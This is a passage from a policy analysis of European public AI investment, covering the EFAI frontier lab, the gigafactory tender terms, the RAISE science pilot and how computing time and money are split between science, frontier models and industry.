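EFAI seems to have grown out of the Frontier AI Initiative. The Commission announced that programme in October 2025, and France and Germany presented plans for frontier AI at a summit in Berlin the following month, according to the Jacques Delors Centre. The plans included a laboratory with the same name as the programme. The news service MLex followed the laboratory's progress through internal documents. In *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, Bertuzzi (2026) named France, Germany and the Commission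 as the driving forces and gave a launch date of late March 2026. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described a non-profit that would create new companies and study "world models", among other things, but still had no funding, location or leader.

EFAI is very probably this laboratory under a new name, eight months late, since it has the same main backers, legal form and research interests. The Grand Challenge and the Expert Forum belong to the same Commission programme, but EUROPA is a separate project with its own computing time.

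The two projects also differ technically. EUROPA is meant to match existing models using a known method. EFAI is to study new basic designs for AI systems, and Le Fil IA gives models of the physical world as an example. Today's language models learn mainly by predicting the next token in a text, whereas a world model learns to predict what will happen in a physical scene, such as when a robot pushes a cup. If world models work well, they could matter more to Europe's manufacturers than a slight improvement in chatbots.

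SPRIND is funding a similar effort with German money. *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025), which announced SPRIND's Next Frontier AI programme, warned that Europe will become more dependent if it trains no models of its own. Teams entering the programme's competition had to propose at least a tenfold improvement in something that matters, such as energy use or the amount of data a system needs. Markus Wulfmeier, a former Google DeepMind researcher, argued in an interview with SPRIND that the field has concentrated on a few methods and left whole research directions open.

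Private investors are interested too. Yann LeCun, formerly a leading scientist at Meta, has founded AMI Labs in Paris to develop world models. The company raised about $1 billion from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, according to the Dutch news site IO+. That is roughly as much as EFAI's initial funding. The investment is some evidence that the idea is credible, but it also makes the need for government funding less obvious. CFG answers that a non-profit can pursue risky research without commercial pressure to release a product.

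### Whether Europe can catch up

Most doubts about a European frontier model are about scale. The United States has at least fifteen times as much AI computing capacity as the EU. EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 is €8.2 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 that it expected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, much of it on AI infrastructure.

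EFAI does not come close to closing this gap. Its private pledges amount to €160 million a year. If it gets 100 million GPU-hours a year, and each is worth €2, that adds €200 million. CFG cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. By that standard, EFAI's €360 million a year would be too little to compete head-on. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a "CERN for AI" would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. CFG's enthusiasm for EFAI is therefore a little surprising, since EFAI would have perhaps a thirtieth of that sum over the same period.

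Europe could pool resources with other countries, as *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes for "bridge powers" caught between the United States and China. The EU has begun by opening its supercomputers to Canadian researchers and start-ups. *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reports that even together, Europe and Canada have far less computing power than the American data centres. Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML have promised to develop more European computing capacity, and the gigafactories and a proposed equity fund are also meant to help.

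Supporters can reply that Europe need not repeat everything the leaders have paid for, because its developers can start from open models. A European company can download one, adapt it to European languages or industries and run it on its own machines, where no foreign supplier can switch it off. But the original developer may keep its next model closed, leaving Europe with an aging one. Open models from abroad therefore protect Europe better against a sudden loss of access than against falling behind.

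More efficient training methods also help. DeepSeek's training run needed less than a tenth of the GPU-hours Meta had reported a few months earlier for a model with fewer parameters. Any European laboratory can use the methods DeepSeek published, but so can the American companies, which can apply the savings to much larger runs. Efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of capability, which helps EUROPA's users, but it does little to change who leads.

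A new architecture could change that, because large investments in today's methods would then be less of an advantage. This is the best argument for EFAI, and the hardest to assess. Most attempts at a fundamentally new design will probably fail. If one succeeds, the leading companies can copy it and train it on far more processors. The inventors could prevent this by keeping the design secret, but that would be hard to reconcile with running an open laboratory. EFAI could still be worth €1 billion as research, but governments should not count on it to end their dependence within the envoy's 18 months.

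Others think Europe should put less effort into leading in AI. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, describes a choice between joining the expensive race to train the most advanced models and deploying AI widely. Five researchers who commented on a German agreement with Nvidia in October 2026 thought Europe's best chances of catching up were in specific applications. *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agreement as sensible but no replacement for Europe's own hardware and software.

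Assured access to foreign models looks like the most realistic way to get frontier capability soon, and it is much cheaper than a domestic project on the scale CFG proposes. But it relies on promises, and a contract does not protect a European hospital or laboratory if the American government forbids the supplier to fulfil it. Europe could threaten to retaliate, for example by restricting exports of ASML's machines, which chipmakers need to make the most advanced processors, but that would hurt European industry too. A domestic model somewhat behind the frontier would at least keep essential services running while the two sides negotiated. EUROPA could plausibly provide one, which is a more modest aim than matching the best models.

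## Where the two aims compete for money and computing time

Large European models and RAISE's research networks both need processors, and the Commission plans to supply both from the AI gigafactories. EuroHPC opened the tender for these sites on 30 July 2026.

### How the tender works

Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), private consortia will pay for, build and run the gigafactories. The EU and national governments will buy part of the computing time.

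A company can bid alone, in a group or through a new company set up for the project. Bidders need a combined turnover of more than €200 million a year and recent experience of building and running a data centre of at least 5 megawatts. Five megawatts is a low threshold, since even a medium-sized gigafactory should eventually reach 120 megawatts. The site must be in the EU and the lead company must be under European control. Other members can come from dozens of countries outside the EU, including the United States, Britain and India but not China.

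There are two lots, one for medium and one for large sites. Each site opens at a reduced size and expands later if the next EU budget provides the money.

| | Lot 1: medium | Lot 2: large |
|---|---|---|
| Sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum processors at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum processors after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
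| EU money per site, expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The processor numbers are in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Bidders should use newer chips, whose numbers EuroHPC converts with a performance formula. If a new chip scored three times as high as an H100, a full-size large site would need about 33,000 of them.

The EU will also pay no more than 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would need to spend €5.9 billion on that equipment. EuroHPC estimates the total investment at €4 billion to €5 billion per site, or more. A €5 billion site could get at most €850 million from the EU, even if the consortium spent everything on computing equipment.

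National governments must at least match the EU's payment, and several can share the cost. EuroHPC will not consider a bid unless the host country has committed in writing to pay.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) provides the legal basis and allows either an upfront contribution to the equipment or a guaranteed purchase of computing time. EuroHPC JU at first planned to let bidders choose, but the final tender offers only the purchase. Payments begin once a site has passed a technical audit, no later than 18 months after the contract, and continue for five years. Taxpayers therefore don't pay for a site that never opens, but the consortium must fund construction long before most of the public payments arrive.

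Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, thinks the arrangement looks more like "a public subsidy for private enterprise" than a traditional EU-funded resource. That fairly describes who controls the sites, though the public gets computing time for its money.

### Why the two lots have different deadlines

Bids for both lots were originally due on 12 November 2026. The Commission postponed the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), published on 22 October. The absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days.

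On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for Lot 1 to 4 February 2027 so that all member states could complete their national budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. It kept the 3 December deadline for Lot 2, presumably because the governments backing the large sites were further along. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* reported in October that bureaucracy was holding up the planned gigafactory in Czechia.

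Bidding for the large sites may not have closed. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), dated 30 November, reports a further extension to 30 December, which conflicts with EuroHPC's notice.

### How much of the money is firm

The Commission hopes for €30 billion of investment in total. Up to €10 billion of this would be public, according to ERA Portal Austria. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts expected private investment at more than €20 billion.

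Only about €1 billion of this is a firm EU commitment (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), and it covers the first phase at all seven sites. National governments should add at least another €1 billion. Eighteen governments have signed the joint procurement agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, but the delay to Lot 1 suggests that some still have to find the money.

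The remaining €8 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from governments, depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Bidders must submit a binding plan for expanding to full size even though the EU and governments have not yet committed to spending this money.

### Who gets the publicly bought time

The EU and each participating government receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. EuroHPC's governing board sets the rules for the EU's share, and each government manages its own. Public buyers may also resell their time, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary slides for bidders.

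Science and frontier models both have a claim on the EU's share of computing time. Under the regulation, the board must reserve computing resources for EU-funded research and innovation projects, with guaranteed availability and priority in the queue. EuroHPC may also give free computing time to the winners of frontier-model competitions like the one EUROPA won. The Council of the European Union set no percentage for either use, but it required the board to step in if some types of user get much less time than their demand would justify.

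The reserve for research also covers more than science. A company developing a language model with Horizon Europe money could qualify, and so could the AI laboratories in RAISE. Even a large reserve might therefore leave little for biologists or materials scientists.

In the tender, EuroHPC JU divides the purchased time by type of service. At medium sites, half is for tools and infrastructure that let users develop their own models, and half is for ready-made AI services. At large sites, the split is 60 to 40. EuroHPC JU considers the development tools particularly relevant to scientists and AI developers, and the ready-made services to public administrations and small companies. Scientists and model developers would therefore mostly compete for the time set aside for development tools.

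Developers of large models may have an advantage there. If public buyers request it, operators must try to provide an undivided block of processors for exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large foundation model. Smaller projects could then have to wait.

### What happened to the €600 million

In its AI in Science Strategy, the European Commission promised "EU scientists and startups" dedicated access to the gigafactories, with up to €600 million from Horizon Europe. It listed this as part of the RAISE pilot, although the money is separate from the pilot's €107 million. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches RAISE to promote use of artificial intelligence in science* also describes the €600 million as a way for RAISE to secure computing time. Science|Business, however, reported that the money would be "diverted" from Horizon Europe to the gigafactories.

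The money seems to have gone into EuroHPC's general budget. In January 2026 the Council raised the limit on Horizon Europe's contribution to EuroHPC from €900 million, set in the original 2021 regulation, to €1.66 billion. Of the €760 million increase, €160 million is for quantum research, which leaves €600 million. If all of that goes to the first phase of the gigafactories, Horizon Europe, which is a research programme, will supply 60% of the EU's €1 billion.

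Scientists have no fixed share in return. In the tender, EuroHPC lists researchers as one user group alongside public authorities, entrepreneurs, industry and small companies. Only the reserve for EU-funded research remains from the original promise, and the board could set that at 5% or at 60%.

### The sums side by side

| | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | Budgeted |
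| Horizon Europe money for gigafactory access | Up to €600 million | Budgeted; probably included in the next row |
| Gigafactories, first phase, EU | Up to €1 billion | Budgeted |
| Gigafactories, first phase, governments | At least €1 billion | Pledged, not yet by all |
| Gigafactories, expansion, EU and governments | Up to €8 billion | Proposed |
| EFAI, initial funding | More than €1 billion | Pledged |

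The RAISE pilot's funding is about 1% of the €10 billion in public money for gigafactories, about 5% of the €2 billion for the first phase, and about a tenth of EFAI's initial funding.

The 1% figure exaggerates the imbalance, because the pilot covers two budget years while the gigafactory contracts run for six and a half. Grants and computing purchases also pay for different things. A grant can pay for researchers' salaries, data collection, experiments and some computing time. Computing time alone is of little use to a laboratory without good data or people who can train a model.

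Some of the gigafactory money will also benefit science. If governments spent the full €10 billion and researchers in other disciplines got 10% of the publicly bought computing time, their share would be worth €1 billion, more than nine times the pilot's budget. The rules for allocating the time may therefore matter more to scientists than the size of RAISE.

### The same comparison in GPU-hours

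A site with 100,000 processors running without interruption would provide 100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million GPU-hours a year. Real sites provide less because of maintenance and idle time.

| | Processors | GPU-hours a year (million) |
|---|---|---|
| One large gigafactory at opening | 40,000 | 350 |
| One large gigafactory after expansion | 100,000 | 876 |
| The EU's part of that site, at 17% | 17,000 | 149 |
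| All seven gigafactories after expansion | 600,000 | 5,256 |
| EFAI (reported, unconfirmed) | About 11,400 | 100 |

EFAI's reported 100 million GPU-hours would be only about 2% of the total across all seven full-size sites. But public funders would buy at most about a third of that total, and EFAI's allocation would use two thirds of the EU's share of one large site.

Computing time is scarcer in the first phase. At the €2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for training costs, the EU's €1 billion would buy 500 million GPU-hours over five years, or 100 million a year, the same as EFAI's reported allocation. Governments' matching purchases would roughly double that amount, although ready-made services will probably cost more than €2 an hour.

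Competition for computing time is likely to be greatest before any gigafactory opens. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to start operating within 18 months, so the first may not open until the second half of 2028. EFAI should start in the second quarter of 2027 and would need existing public machines until a gigafactory opens. If EuroHPC had 60,000 comparable processors, the illustrative figure used earlier for EUROPA's prize, then 100 million GPU-hours would be 19% of its annual capacity. Researchers already struggle to get time on these machines. Governments could reduce the competition by using national computers for EFAI or by renting commercial capacity.

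### Industry before both

A third view is that industrial use should come before both science and a frontier model. Nineteen states backed an industrial AI project in September 2026, and the Tony Blair Institute's option of deploying AI widely is consistent with this view. The argument is that most of the economic benefit of AI comes from companies using it, and few in the EU did so in 2024. A manufacturer can adapt an open model now, without waiting for EUROPA or a new scientific discovery.

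The main objection, as with commercial AI tools in science, is that companies that profit from AI can pay for it themselves. It is also unclear how many companies are short of processors rather than staff who know how to use them.

EuroHPC wants the gigafactories to be "predominantly industrial". Public buyers would take about a third of the computing time at most, leaving the operator of a large site with about 580 million GPU-hours a year to sell. At €2 each, other customers would have to spend almost €1.2 billion a year to buy them all.

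The European Commission's *76 respondents express interest* reports that companies and investors expected to acquire at least three million processors in total. These early expressions of interest were not binding and came from potential builders, who are not necessarily the future users. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece, describes the public purchases as "guaranteed demand". The need for such a guarantee is some evidence that investors doubt European customers alone would fill the sites.

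Foreign cloud companies could fill the gap. EuroHPC lets consortia rent capacity to large international providers, which can run their own services on it without meeting all the conditions on European control, though they must accept screening of their users. The German AI association has raised concerns about the role of foreign cloud providers in a letter. The concern is reasonable, since a site that depends on an American company for most of its income may find it hard to favour European customers. But if such companies were excluded, fewer gigafactories might find investors.

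Buying American chips would also leave Europe dependent on the United States. According to EuroHPC JU's slides, consortia that buy American processors must ensure compliance with any American restrictions on their use. A gigafactory would protect European users if a foreign cloud provider withdrew its service, but would only partly protect them from action by the American government.

### The next EU budget

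RAISE and the gigafactories both depend on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission has proposed €175 billion for the successor to Horizon Europe, compared with €93.5 billion for the current programme. The proposal includes the AI "moonshot". Liviu Stirbat, head of the Commission's unit for AI in science, told the Copenhagen summit that the moonshot could include "physics based, or science-based AI", Science|Business reported. He said the idea was to prepare for the next generation of AI, "not really trying to chase the train now". The moonshot would therefore be closer to EFAI than to EUROPA, and could fund similar research.

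The Commission also wants to double Horizon Europe's annual spending on AI by 2028. From the 2025 level, that would mean an increase from €1.6 billion to €3.2 billion. Spending on AI in science would rise from about €700 million to €1.4 billion, so its share of the total would stay at about 44%.

Gigafactory expansion could upset that balance. EuroHPC JU does not yet know which programme would provide the EU's additional €4 billion. If the research programme again supplied 60%, it would pay €2.4 billion, more than 20 times the budget of the RAISE pilot. Scientists would then have a strong case for a fixed share of the computing time.

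A reported €50 billion equity fund would buy stakes in companies to sell later at a profit. It could help a model developer or a gigafactory operator, but not a public protein database, which has no shares to sell. The €50 billion is therefore not directly comparable with the sums in the table.

None of the money for 2028 and beyond had been settled when EuroHPC published the tender. EuroHPC warned bidders that the amounts were only indicative and depended on negotiations between the EU institutions, and it left those terms unchanged in November 2026. National governments must agree on the overall budget unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent. If they have not approved it by the start of 2028, the EU will keep its 2027 spending limits until they do, and new money for RAISE and the gigafactories will probably have to wait.
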